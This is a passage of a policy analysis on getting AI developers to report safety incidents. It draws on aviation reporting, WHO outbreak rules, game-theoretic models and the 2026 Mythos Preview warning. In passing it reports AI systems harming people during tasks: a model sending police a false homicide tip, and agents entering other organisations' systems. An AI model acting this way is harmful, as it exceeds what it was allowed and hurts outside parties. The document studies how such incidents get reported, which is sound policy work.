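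In the industries studied, companies usually must report severe harm to a regulator, while near misses tend to go through voluntary systems. AI law could likewise require developers to report catastrophes to the state and let them report near misses voluntarily to a neutral body. Some events would belong in both systems. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was a near miss if the concern is mass casualties, but it was also a completed break-in at the company.

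Some evidence suggests that protection encourages reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if plaintiffs couldn't obtain the reports, though they might not act as they predicted.

Some evidence also supports holding companies accountable. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. Companies may have taken more care because they expected consequences, and a system that promised none might have lost that benefit.

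Companies may not join a reporting system even if it protects them well. NASA also runs the confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on the aviation one, but most railroads never joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit, because developers compete intensely and already resist sharing technical information. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. A regulator that worked as closely with developers as the FAA does with airlines might also start to serve the developers' interests.

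### What followed the disclosures of 2026

The disclosures of 2026 give some idea of what a developer with little protection loses by reporting an incident (L_r), though this loss is hard to separate from the harm the incident itself does to the developer.

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October about its model's false homicide tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Fortune reported that the department called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip had gone to a spam folder, so if Anthropic had said nothing, the police might never have learned where it came from and the company could have avoided the criticism. But the police objected to how late the report was, and most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Protection for reporters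 would not have shortened that part of the delay, though more frequent searches of the company's logs might have.

A week later, on 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). Each demand was more than 50 pages long. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the FTC asked for material on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. This suggests the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

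This sequence doesn't show that the companies' disclosures caused the investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to the summer, before Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia tip. Journalists, victims and outside researchers had also exposed some of the year's incidents. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) describes the probe as coming amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents. If the earlier silence attracted the FTC, prompt reporting might have reduced the legal risk. Once an investigation is open, however, the agency can demand a developer's own incident reports.

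The FTC also planned to send demands to "third-party AI organizations". If these include the outside evaluators that study incidents, a confidentiality agreement between an evaluator and a developer may not keep the evaluator's records from the government. A statute limiting how agencies may use the reports would offer firmer protection than a contract.

In Europe, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach led more directly to an investigation. But the breach was already public, and the AI Office complained that OpenAI had told it too little.

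### What protection costs other people

Protecting developers can disadvantage the people they harm. A person injured by an AI system may have no good evidence except the developer's report, and could lose the case if the law keeps that report out of court. The law could exclude the report but leave the logs, emails and witnesses available. This helps only victims who know what happened, so a law that keeps reports confidential would also need to require developers to notify anyone harmed. Wei and Heim point out that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. If they do, victims may also find little evidence when reports are not protected.

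Preserving victims' claims weakens the incentive to report. In the example, if the report is confidential and the state waives the fine but lawsuits go ahead, the developer still loses $12 million by reporting. The penalty for hiding then has to be $80 million instead of zero. Near misses largely avoid this conflict. Outsiders also seldom discover them, so protection seems most useful for reports of near misses, where it also takes the least from anyone else.

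A developer might also use reporting to gain immunity, releasing a risky agent, filing a form after each failure and carrying on as before. The exclusion for recklessness is meant to prevent this, and the FAA's ten-day deadline stops people from delaying a report to see whether anyone notices. The words "should have been aware" in the FAA's rule would matter even more for AI, since a developer couldn't keep its protection by failing to search its logs.

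The FAA's five-year condition would be harder to copy. A developer that finds several incidents a year would use up its waiver on the first one that led to a formal finding, and would then have less reason to report the rest. A legislature could instead withdraw protection when the same kind of failure happens again, much as the EPA excludes repeated patterns of violations from its discounts.

Vague exclusions weaken the incentive to report for honest developers too. Lawyers could argue, for example, over whether the configuration error in Anthropic's hacking tests was inadvertent or reckless. Suppose protection would cut a developer's loss from $20 million to $5 million, but the developer thinks it has only an even chance of qualifying. It would expect to lose $12.5 million by reporting, so the penalty for hiding would have to be $85 million instead of $10 million. Published examples of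 what counts as reckless would therefore help a great deal.

Confidentiality also keeps the public from hearing about failures, so customers can't avoid the products that fail. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have already used court orders and confidential settlements to hide product defects. European countries publish anonymised aviation safety reviews every year, but aviation has enough companies that describing an incident needn't identify the one involved. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a useful description of the attack on Hugging Face would identify OpenAI even without naming it. A regulator could delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem, but a developer that expects to lose customers in six months will take that into account when deciding whether to report.

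A duty to repair gives the public something in return for not seeing confidential reports. If a developer keeps its protection only by fixing the problems it reports and showing that the fixes work, it can no longer file a report instead of making its product safer.

### Safe harbors for AI developers

In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that regulation protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. This could mean only that filing a report creates no new liability, or it could also protect developers from liability for the incident they report. The second reading would limit victims' legal claims far more.

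GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve, require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, and make developers plan repairs and check that they carry them out, as well as pilot safe harbors. These measures would support a safe harbor because preserved logs would let a regulator check whether a report was candid, and better tracing would make it riskier not to report.

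A trial makes sense because nobody knows how much of a developer's loss from reporting (L_r) a government can remove. A state's promises don't bind the FTC, but Congress could bar federal agencies and courts from using the reports. Neither a state nor Congress can stop customers from leaving once they hear about an incident.

A good test of a trial would be whether developers report serious near misses that left no trace outside the company, rather than how many reports they file. A regulator could estimate how many of these near misses went unreported by comparing the reports with a random sample of preserved logs.

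## Disease outbreaks: notification under the International Health Regulations

Governments can also encourage reporting by offering something in return. A country that reports a disease outbreak may receive vaccines, laboratory support and expert teams, but it may also lose tourists and export markets. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) states that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

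The International Health Regulations set the rules for reporting disease outbreaks. They bind 197 parties, almost every country, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers them. The current version dates from 2005 and took effect in June 2007.

### Four questions and 24 hours

Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a government that learns of a possible outbreak works through four questions, set out in Annex 2:

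- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must also keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of its response. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, it must notify WHO after a single case.

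This trigger is much wider than the American definition of a critical safety incident. An event can count as serious even if few or no people have fallen ill, and a country's need for outside help also counts towards seriousness. Under the fourth question, the risk of trade and travel restrictions, which is a government's main reason for hiding an outbreak, becomes a reason it must report one. A government that knows too little to answer the questions should still consult WHO.

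WHO generally can't pass a notification on to other countries until it has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders. It can do so earlier in some cases, such as when the country can't contain the outbreak or control measures seem unlikely to work. Countries therefore get the least confidentiality for the outbreaks that others would most want to know about.

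### When a government says nothing

WHO can use unofficial sources, such as news reports, without waiting for a government to report an outbreak, but it must first ask the country concerned to verify the information. The country has 24 hours to send an initial reply and any details it has. Other countries must tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, if they find imported cases that could spread the disease.

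WHO then offers to help assess and control the outbreak. If the country declines and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. Until recently the regulations said only that WHO "may" do so, as the marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows.

A country that breaks these rules faces no fine. Disputes go to negotiation, and to arbitration only if the countries involved accept it. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) argue that penalties would do little anyway, because WHO can usually prove that a country hid an outbreak only after it has become an epidemic, and by then the country has suffered so much that a penalty adds little.

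The Regulations are also meant to limit what a country loses by reporting. Other countries may go beyond WHO's advice, but their measures must not restrict travel and trade more than reasonable alternatives would. A country whose measures significantly disrupt travel or trade must tell WHO within 48 hours, explain its reasons, and review the measures within three months. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but can't overrule it.

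### SARS and Omicron

In November 2002, health officials in the Chinese province of Guangdong told the national health ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. China did not report the outbreak to WHO until early February 2003, and it kept WHO's teams out of Guangdong until early April. In late February, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night at a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people on the same floor, including visitors from Canada and Singapore and a businessman who went on to Vietnam. By June, the disease, SARS, had killed more than 800 people, according to Resources' *The right combination of carrots and sticks*.

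The Regulations in force during the SARS outbreak did not require China to report it, because they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, as Laxminarayan and Malani note. China had reason to fear travel and trade restrictions, but part of the problem was that the Regulations required reports of so few diseases. Narrow reporting requirements were also part of the problem in California after the Hugging Face breach.

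South African scientists found a new variant of the Covid-19 virus in November 2021, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November, only about two weeks after a laboratory had collected the earliest confirmed sample. Within two days, WHO had named the variant Omicron, Britain had halted flights from South Africa and five nearby countries, and the United States had announced restrictions on eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that these bans punished the country for being good at sequencing viruses.

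The bans may have given other countries a little time, but Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain and the United States dropped their bans within about five weeks, before the three-month review that the Regulations require. A review that late does little to limit the loss when most of it comes in the first few weeks.

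### The rules in late 2026

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. Eleven countries initially rejected them, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. The amendments create a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and tell WHO to remove barriers to vaccines and other health products during emergencies. They also set up a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger body to check compliance, but the committee's terms describe it as "non-punitive".

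A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, would tie reporting more closely to rewards. WHO's members adopted it in May 2025, but countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Indonesia had similarly demanded access to vaccines in return for bird flu samples in 2008.

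Negotiators are still working on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). At their September 2026 meeting they could not agree on what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, as Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. In November they aimed to have a text ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

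### A model of the decision to report

In *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) treat a government's choice about reporting an outbreak as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the others draw conclusions from what it does. The 2007 version of the model has three players: a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners, and WHO. Only the country knows its own level of risk, how hard it has looked for disease and what its tests found. It can prove a positive test but not a negative one, because negative results are easy to fake.

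The game runs as follows:

1. The country decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks.
2. An outbreak may occur, and the country's tests may or may not detect it.
3. If a test is positive, the country decides whether to report it.
4. If it reports, WHO sends medical help and trading partners impose sanctions, such as import bans. If it doesn't, it gets no help, but partners may impose sanctions anyway because they suspect an outbreak.
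5. The outbreak may become an epidemic. WHO's help makes this less likely.

The country cares about its own deaths and lost trade, but not about deaths abroad. Its trading partners care about their own deaths and lost trade. WHO cares about deaths everywhere and the cost of its help.

Let S be what sanctions cost a country that reports, and R what they cost one that stays silent. Let *a* be the chance that a positive test is right, *d* the amount by which WHO's help lowers the chance of an epidemic, and H what an epidemic would cost the country. Reporting costs the country no more than silence when

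S − R ≤ a × d × H

In a hypothetical example, an epidemic would cost the country $2 billion, and help would cut its probability from 50 to 20 percent. If the test is certain to be right, the help is worth $600 million. If reporting the outbreak leads to sanctions that cost $800 million, and staying silent leads to none, the government is better off hiding it.

WHO and the trading partners can't easily fix this together, because WHO controls the help, the partners control the sanctions, and neither can commit the other. WHO also can't credibly threaten to withhold help, because once a country has reported an outbreak, WHO will want to contain it. Paying for better surveillance doesn't much change whether a country reports either, since the country has already spent the money by the time it decides.

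### Sanctions on countries that stay silent

Suppose trading partners suspect an outbreak and impose sanctions costing $300 million before the country reports it. Reporting then adds only $500 million in sanctions and still brings help worth $600 million, so the country reports. Sanctions discourage reporting only to the extent that reporting makes them heavier.

Malani and Laxminarayan give examples of such early sanctions. In 2005, Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries out of fear of bird flu. In 2006, people in France cut their poultry consumption by 20 percent before anyone had found the virus there. US beef exports fell 80 percent after mad cow disease appeared in American cattle in 2003, although no human infections had occurred.

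These sanctions also hurt countries that have no outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan suggest that WHO could offer to audit such countries so that they can prove they are safe. Suppose five countries have outbreak risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent. Partners who can't tell them apart treat each as a 3 percent risk, so the two safest ask for an audit. The average risk among the rest rises to 4 percent, which gives the third country a reason to ask, and then the fourth. Only the riskiest country refuses. This works only if the audits are credible and cheap enough to be worth having.

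### Why better tests may not help

A more accurate test gives a country better information, but it also makes a report more alarming to everyone else. Suppose a fifth of positive tests are false alarms, so that help is worth $480 million on average. Partners impose sanctions that cost a country $700 million if it reports and $300 million if it doesn't. The country reports, because the extra $400 million in sanctions is less than the help is worth.

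A new test then removes the false alarms, and help is worth $600 million again. But partners now take a report more seriously and raise their sanctions to $900 million. They also cut their sanctions on a country that reports nothing to $200 million, because they assume its tests would have found any outbreak. Reporting now adds $700 million in sanctions, which is more than the help is worth, so the country hides an outbreak that it would have reported with the worse test.

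This outcome is not inevitable, since WHO may also send more help in response to a more reliable report. Health agencies have mostly wanted tests that miss fewer infections, but Malani and Laxminarayan argue that avoiding false alarms may matter as much, because a country gains nothing from medical help if it has no outbreak.

### What unofficial reports add

Rumours, press stories and doctors' messages can alert trading partners to an outbreak even if the government doesn't report it. If a rumour has already led partners to impose sanctions, reporting adds less to the country's losses and still brings help. Without a rumour, partners worry less about an outbreak, so staying silent becomes safer. More accurate rumours therefore encourage governments to report mainly when the news has already spread. In the published version of their paper, Malani and Laxminarayan conclude that informal surveillance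 is less likely than better testing to discourage disclosure.

Ge (2023), in *Empowered by Information*, looked for this effect. Since 1997, WHO has worked with Canada on a system that scans news media for signs of outbreaks, but before the 2005 reform WHO couldn't act on what it found until the government concerned had confirmed it. Ge counted WHO's public outbreak notices for 152 countries from 1996 to 2015. After the reform, the gap in notices narrowed between countries with weak political, economic and travel ties to the United States and countries with closer ties. An independent database of outbreaks did not show the same change, so the narrowing probably doesn't reflect where disease occurred.

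Ge argues that these countries had the most reason to hide outbreaks until WHO could expose them, because they had expected tough restrictions and little help. But the reform also let WHO publish notices without a government's consent, so some of the increase may come from WHO's own disclosures rather than from more candid governments.

Ge also cites China's report of unusual pneumonia at the end of 2019 as a success for the reform. This seems generous, because WHO's office in China found a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website, and WHO then asked the government for more information. The case is better evidence that unofficial sources can start verification than that the reform led China to volunteer the news.

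### Meningitis in Africa

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014), co-written by the model's two creators, tests its main idea on meningitis, using the number of cases that 54 African countries reported to WHO from 1966 to 2002. During that period, one change increased the drawbacks of reporting and another increased the benefits.

After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988 onward. The vaccine cost $55 in 1987, more than many travellers from affected countries could afford. Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where meningitis was common, so a government that reported cases could make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens.

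The second change followed a large outbreak in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996. WHO formed an international group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold. A government now needed to report its cases to get this vaccine. By the time of the study, the group had supplied close to 30 million doses.

Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether each country reported any meningitis cases each year, and how this changed from year to year. They compared three periods, leaving out 1988 and 1996 because the rules changed then. They used measles as a control, since neither rule change should have affected measles reports. The table shows the yearly change in the share of countries reporting, in percentage points, compared with the trend from 1980 to 1987.

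| Reports of | After the Hajj rules, 1989–1995 | After the vaccine supply began, 1997–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, all 54 countries | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles, all 54 countries | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Meningitis compared with measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |
| Meningitis, countries more than 1 percent Muslim | −5.4 | +5.3 |
| Meningitis, other countries | −2.4 | +13.5 |

Each change in the first row is about three countries a year. The changes for measles are too small to distinguish from chance. Once measles is taken into account, the evidence for the rise after 1996 remains strong, but the evidence for the earlier fall is weaker. The comparison between Muslim and other countries is weaker still, because the number of observations implies that the second group contained only six countries.

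Reporting fell mainly in countries that had reported few cases in the past. Twenty-one of the 54 countries belong to the "meningitis belt", where outbreaks are common. Between 1966 and 1979, they averaged four and a half times as many cases as the others. After 1988, reporting fell sharply outside the belt but much less inside it, and the total number of reported cases did not fall significantly. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that a country with a long record of large outbreaks could not credibly claim to have none. After 1996, reporting also rose most sharply outside the belt.

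The same pattern is some evidence against the objection that reporting fell because the Hajj rules got more people vaccinated and so reduced meningitis itself. If that were the reason, reporting should also have fallen clearly in the worst-affected countries, and it did not. The vaccine supply should likewise have reduced outbreaks after 1996, yet more countries reported them.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. WHO introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis when the vaccine supply began. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that this would have helped most inside the belt, where reporting rose less, but countries there were already likely to report, so they had less room to improve. The 1996 epidemic may also have made governments everywhere more alert. It is also a little odd that countries with few cases responded most, since they were the least likely to reach the threshold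 for subsidised vaccine. They may have valued the assurance of help if an outbreak grew.

The measure is also crude. A country counted as reporting if it sent in a single case, even months late, so the study can't show whether governments reported sooner or more fully. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that an observational study like this can't prove cause and effect. Still, the results fit the model well and suggest that a useful reward can get those who had not been reporting to start.

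### What could play the part of the vaccine for AI

In the running example, reporting an incident costs a developer $20 million and brings a benefit of $2 million. Without any penalty, the benefit would have to be $18 million for reporting to cost no more than hiding, which is a lot of help for one incident. If the law also kept reports confidential and out of court, reporting would cost $5 million, and $3 million of help would be enough. Assistance is therefore more promising as an addition to legal protection than as a replacement for it.

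Meningitis vaccine was a good reward for reporting. Poor countries struggled to afford it, and a country without meningitis had little immediate use for it. The supplier also needed case numbers to decide who qualified, so a government could not get its help without reporting them.

Help with stolen model weights comes closest to this. A developer can't search a foreign server or arrest a thief, but a government may be able to, or may persuade another government to do it. The developer would want help quickly because it loses money for as long as someone else has its model. To get that help, it would have to explain what the thief took and how, which the government needs to know. The American state laws seldom require developers to report such a theft, so an offer of help could bring in reports that the law doesn't require.

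Governments could also help when agents break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic managed to reach only two of the three organisations that its models had entered by July 2026, and a national cybersecurity agency might have found the right person at the third. This help would mostly benefit the victim, though, so a developer considering hiding the incident would not value it much.

Paying for investigations is less attractive. If the government covered the $4 million investigation in the running example, it would still have to provide another $12 million in benefits to make reporting cost no more than hiding. Taxpayers might reasonably object to giving even the first $4 million to a rich company that had caused the problem. WHO can bring laboratories, vaccine and staff that a health ministry facing an epidemic often lacks, but officials may have little expertise to offer a developer,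 which knows its own models better than any agency does.

The comparison with disease outbreaks is weakest for incidents that stay inside a company. A hidden outbreak can grow, kill the country's own citizens and turn up in a foreign hospital, so a government that hides one is increasingly likely to be exposed and may badly need help. A developer can often end an incident by stopping a test, and outsiders may never see any evidence of it. In the model's terms, *d* and H are then close to zero for the developer, and no amount of technical help would make reporting worthwhile. Stolen weights and agents still active on outside systems are more like outbreaks, because the developer may not be able to stop the harm alone.

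Customers' suspicion of developers that report nothing could have a similar effect to early trade sanctions. In the example, lost customers account for $5 million of the $20 million that reporting costs. If suspicion cost each silent developer $3 million, reporting would cost only $17 million more than silence, and the penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from $160 million to $130 million. However, careful developers with nothing to report would face the same suspicion unless auditors could check their records and clear them.

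The warning about better tests may also apply to AI developers. Detailed logs and good forensic tools would help a developer understand an incident, but they would also make its report more convincing to customers, regulators and plaintiffs. If customers also took a well-equipped developer's silence as a sign that nothing had gone wrong, it would have more reason to stay silent and might even prefer not to investigate. But a government, unlike WHO, can require developers to keep the logs and fine those that hide what they find, so it doesn't have to rely on rewards.

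A valuable reward can also attract exaggerated reports. Saak and Hennessy (2016), in *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, find that when outside help is scarce, local agencies may have reason to request it strategically. A developer might likewise describe an ordinary break-in as an attack by a foreign state to get faster attention. Malani and Laxminarayan add that a country expecting help may do less to prevent outbreaks. The meningitis scheme reduced exaggeration by asking for evidence that cases had passed a threshold. A government helping AI developers could ask for the relevant logs before sending anyone, and refuse further help to a developer that had not fixed the weakness behind an earlier incident.

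## What a safety warning tells a competitor

The example in which every country but the riskiest asks for an audit illustrates a more general argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981 and economists now call unraveling. It concerns verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but not fake. If showing the evidence has no drawback in itself, outsiders should assume the worst about anyone who withholds it, so everyone except the worst party gains by showing it. If AI developers were in this position, their customers' suspicion would lead them to disclose incidents even without a penalty for hiding them.

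### Why silence doesn't give developers away

Suppose customers would pay a developer anything from nothing to $100 million a year, depending on its safety record, and every amount is equally likely. If no developer publishes its record, each gets the average, $50 million. Developers whose records are worth more than that then publish. Customers would now pay each of the rest only $25 million, so the better half of those publish too. This continues until only the developers with the very worst records are silent.

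In 1983, Robert Verrecchia showed that this process stops early if disclosure is costly. If publishing costs $10 million, developers with records worth less than $20 million keep quiet. A developer whose record is worth exactly $20 million would have $10 million left after publishing, and would get the same by staying silent, because the hidden records are worth $10 million on average.

Ronald Dye found another limit in 1985. Outsiders may not know whether a silent party has any evidence to show. Suppose publishing is free, but one developer in four has never tested its model. Developers with records worth less than about $33 million now hide them. Half of the silent developers are untested and worth $50 million on average, and the other half are hiding records worth about $17 million on average. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay every silent developer about $33 million.

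Both limits apply to AI incidents. Unraveling also depends on the safest developers proving that they are safe, but a developer can't easily prove that it has had no incidents.

### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Disclosure can also harm the developer because competitors learn from it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations so that they could repair their own code and open-source software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early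 June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

Competitors also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible and that Anthropic had one. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A week after the warning, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving security professionals access to its models.

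OpenAI may have been reacting to Anthropic's announcement, given the timing, but its programme had existed since February, and Axios reported in April that OpenAI was already finalising a model similar to Mythos. The press had also written about Mythos before the announcement. Even if OpenAI was reacting, giving defenders more access isn't the same as speeding up research.

Even if OpenAI did speed up, the warning may not have been the reason. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card in which it reported a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model. Competitors could read those scores without inferring anything from the warning.

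It is also unclear how large a lead the warning revealed. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a step up over earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that by June, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests.

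Mathematics provides clearer evidence that developers react to news of a competitor's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours concerned a success, but a developer could also infer from a safety warning that a competitor has made progress.

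### A developer, a rival and a hidden lead

Ding models a rival that cannot see test scores and can infer progress only from the warning. The numbers below come from Ding's worked example and have no real units.

1. A developer tests its model and, one time in five, finds verifiable evidence of a danger. It also knows privately whether its research has reached an advanced stage. Of developers with such evidence, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those without it.
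2. A developer with evidence can publish a warning or stay silent. Publishing costs it between 0 and 12, depending on the case. A developer without evidence can't warn.
3. If the developer warns, defenders repair the flaw, which makes an accident less likely.
4. The rival sees whether there was a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates its research. Accelerating makes an accident more likely.

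A warning brings the developer a benefit, b, not counting the cost of publishing. As in the reporting condition, b covers everything the developer gains by reporting, including any subsidy and the developer's own interest in avoiding an accident. If the rival accelerates, an advanced developer loses 3 and any other developer loses 1, because an advanced developer's lead is more valuable.

The rival gains 10 by accelerating if the developer is advanced, and nothing if it isn't. Either way, accelerating lowers its payoff by 3, and accident risk lowers it by another 3 if a warning has confirmed the danger. After a warning, the rival therefore accelerates only if it thinks the developer is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. Without a warning, it considers this too unlikely to justify accelerating and keeps to its plans.

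Let b be 4. If the rival never accelerated, advanced developers would warn as often as others, so 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced developers and the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, a warning would be worth only 1 to an advanced developer and 3 to any other, before the cost of publishing. Many advanced developers would then keep quiet, so only 44 percent of warnings would come from advanced developers and the rival would no longer want to accelerate.

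In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 60.61 percent of warnings. Advanced developers then publish 18.18 percent of their evidence, and other developers publish 28.28 percent. As a result, 60 percent of warnings come from advanced developers, which leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and waiting. A developer that would lose 3 by publishing stays silent if it is advanced, but would publish the same evidence if it weren't. This is a problem for safety because, in the model, advanced developers are the most likely to find dangers.

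Evidence from the drug industry supports part of this. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* finds that a company is 13 percent less likely to report its clinical trial results after a competitor's drug wins approval. So competition seems to affect what companies disclose, but this result doesn't show whether the leaders withhold more than the others.

### What a subsidy does

A government could try to get more warnings by paying for them. In the model this works, but the rival also accelerates more often. The table gives Ding's results for b = 4 and b = 7, along with the same calculations for no subsidy and for the subsidy that minimises accident risk.

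| | No subsidy | Safest subsidy | b = 4 | b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 0 | 1.725 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| b, including the subsidy | 0.75 | 2.475 | 4 | 7 |
| Share of evidence that advanced developers publish | 3.41% | 11.25% | 18.18% | 33.33% |
| Share of evidence that other developers publish | 5.30% | 17.50% | 28.28% | 50.00% |
| Share of warnings that come from advanced developers | 60.00% | 60.00% | 60.00% | 60.87% |
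| Share of warnings after which the rival accelerates | 11.36% | 37.50% | 60.61% | 100.00% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.0202 | −0.0394 | −0.0244 | +0.0767 |

A larger subsidy leads some silent developers to issue warnings, and proportionally more of the advanced ones. If the rival didn't change its behaviour, the share of warnings from advanced developers would rise above 60 percent. Above that level the rival gains by accelerating, so it accelerates more often, until enough advanced developers go quiet again to bring the share back to 60 percent. A regulator that tracked only the number of warnings and the type of developer issuing them would conclude that the subsidy was working, and wouldn't notice that the rival was accelerating more often.

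Each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points through repairs, and each acceleration raises it by 4. Warnings therefore help on average only if the rival accelerates after fewer than three-quarters of them, which requires b to be below 4.95. At b = 7, everyone would be safer if nobody could warn. These effects are small compared with the example's 3.6 percent chance of an accident without warnings, but all the numbers in the example are invented.

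Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce risk in this model. The developer pays to publish and may lose part of its lead, and its only return is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. It wouldn't warn unless the repairs reduced risk by more than a faster rival increased it. This argument fails if the developer has something else to gain, such as publicity or a legal safe harbor. So if Altman was right that the Mythos warning was partly marketing, Anthropic's willingness to issue it doesn't prove that the warning made anyone safer. The argument also fails if the warning protects the developer's own customers while the faster race endangers other people.

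A penalty for concealment would affect a developer's choice much as a subsidy would, since both make silence less attractive relative to a warning. If a government enforced a duty to publish and every developer with evidence complied, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced developers, the rival would accelerate after every warning, and the chance of an accident would be 0.2 points higher than with no warnings. Large fines could therefore increase the risk of an accident if the resulting reports are public.

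### A channel the rival can't see

A confidential channel would let developers warn defenders without telling rivals. If it replaced public warnings, reached the same defenders and never leaked, the rival would have no reason to accelerate. With b at 4, a third of developers with evidence would use it, and the chance of an accident would fall by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.0244. A perfectly enforced duty to report confidentially would cut that chance by 0.6 percentage points.

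Ding also considers a less favorable case, in which developers can choose either channel but the confidential one reaches fewer defenders. A confidential report lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3 and gives the developer a benefit of 3.75 instead of 4. In this case, advanced developers that report do so confidentially about a third of the time, while other developers still warn only in public. The rival accelerates after 8.33 percent of public warnings, down from 60.61 percent, and the overall reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, from 0.0244 to 0.1593 points.

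An advanced developer gains 0.25 more from a public warning than from a confidential report but loses 3 if the rival accelerates, so the two channels are equally good when the chance of acceleration is 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.33 percent. If the chance were higher, every advanced developer would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. If it were lower, they would all warn publicly, and the rival would accelerate every time. The share of public warnings that come from advanced developers stays at 60 percent, so counting public warnings wouldn't reveal this improvement either.

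A confidential channel can be worth having even if it leads to far less repair than a public warning. With b at 4 and no confidential channel, a public warning gains 3 points through repairs but loses about 2.4 of them to the rival's acceleration. A confidential report that achieved a fifth as much repair would do slightly better.

Exempting reports from public records requests, as the American state laws do, would keep rivals from reading them, but the theoretical model's result holds only if rivals also don't know that anyone has filed one. This secrecy is hard to maintain when a rival is among the defenders. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview included Google, which makes the Chrome browser and trains competing models. Anthropic could hardly have helped Google repair its software without revealing that it had a model that could find the flaws.

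A government agency could pass on the details of a flaw without revealing who found it or how. O'Brien and colleagues proposed coordinated confidential reporting of dangerous capabilities along these lines in 2024. But some dangers can't be fixed by a few organisations in private. Anthropic briefed the US Commerce Department and CISA, but it also went public, partly because it expected other companies to have similar models within six to 18 months and wanted the security industry to prepare.

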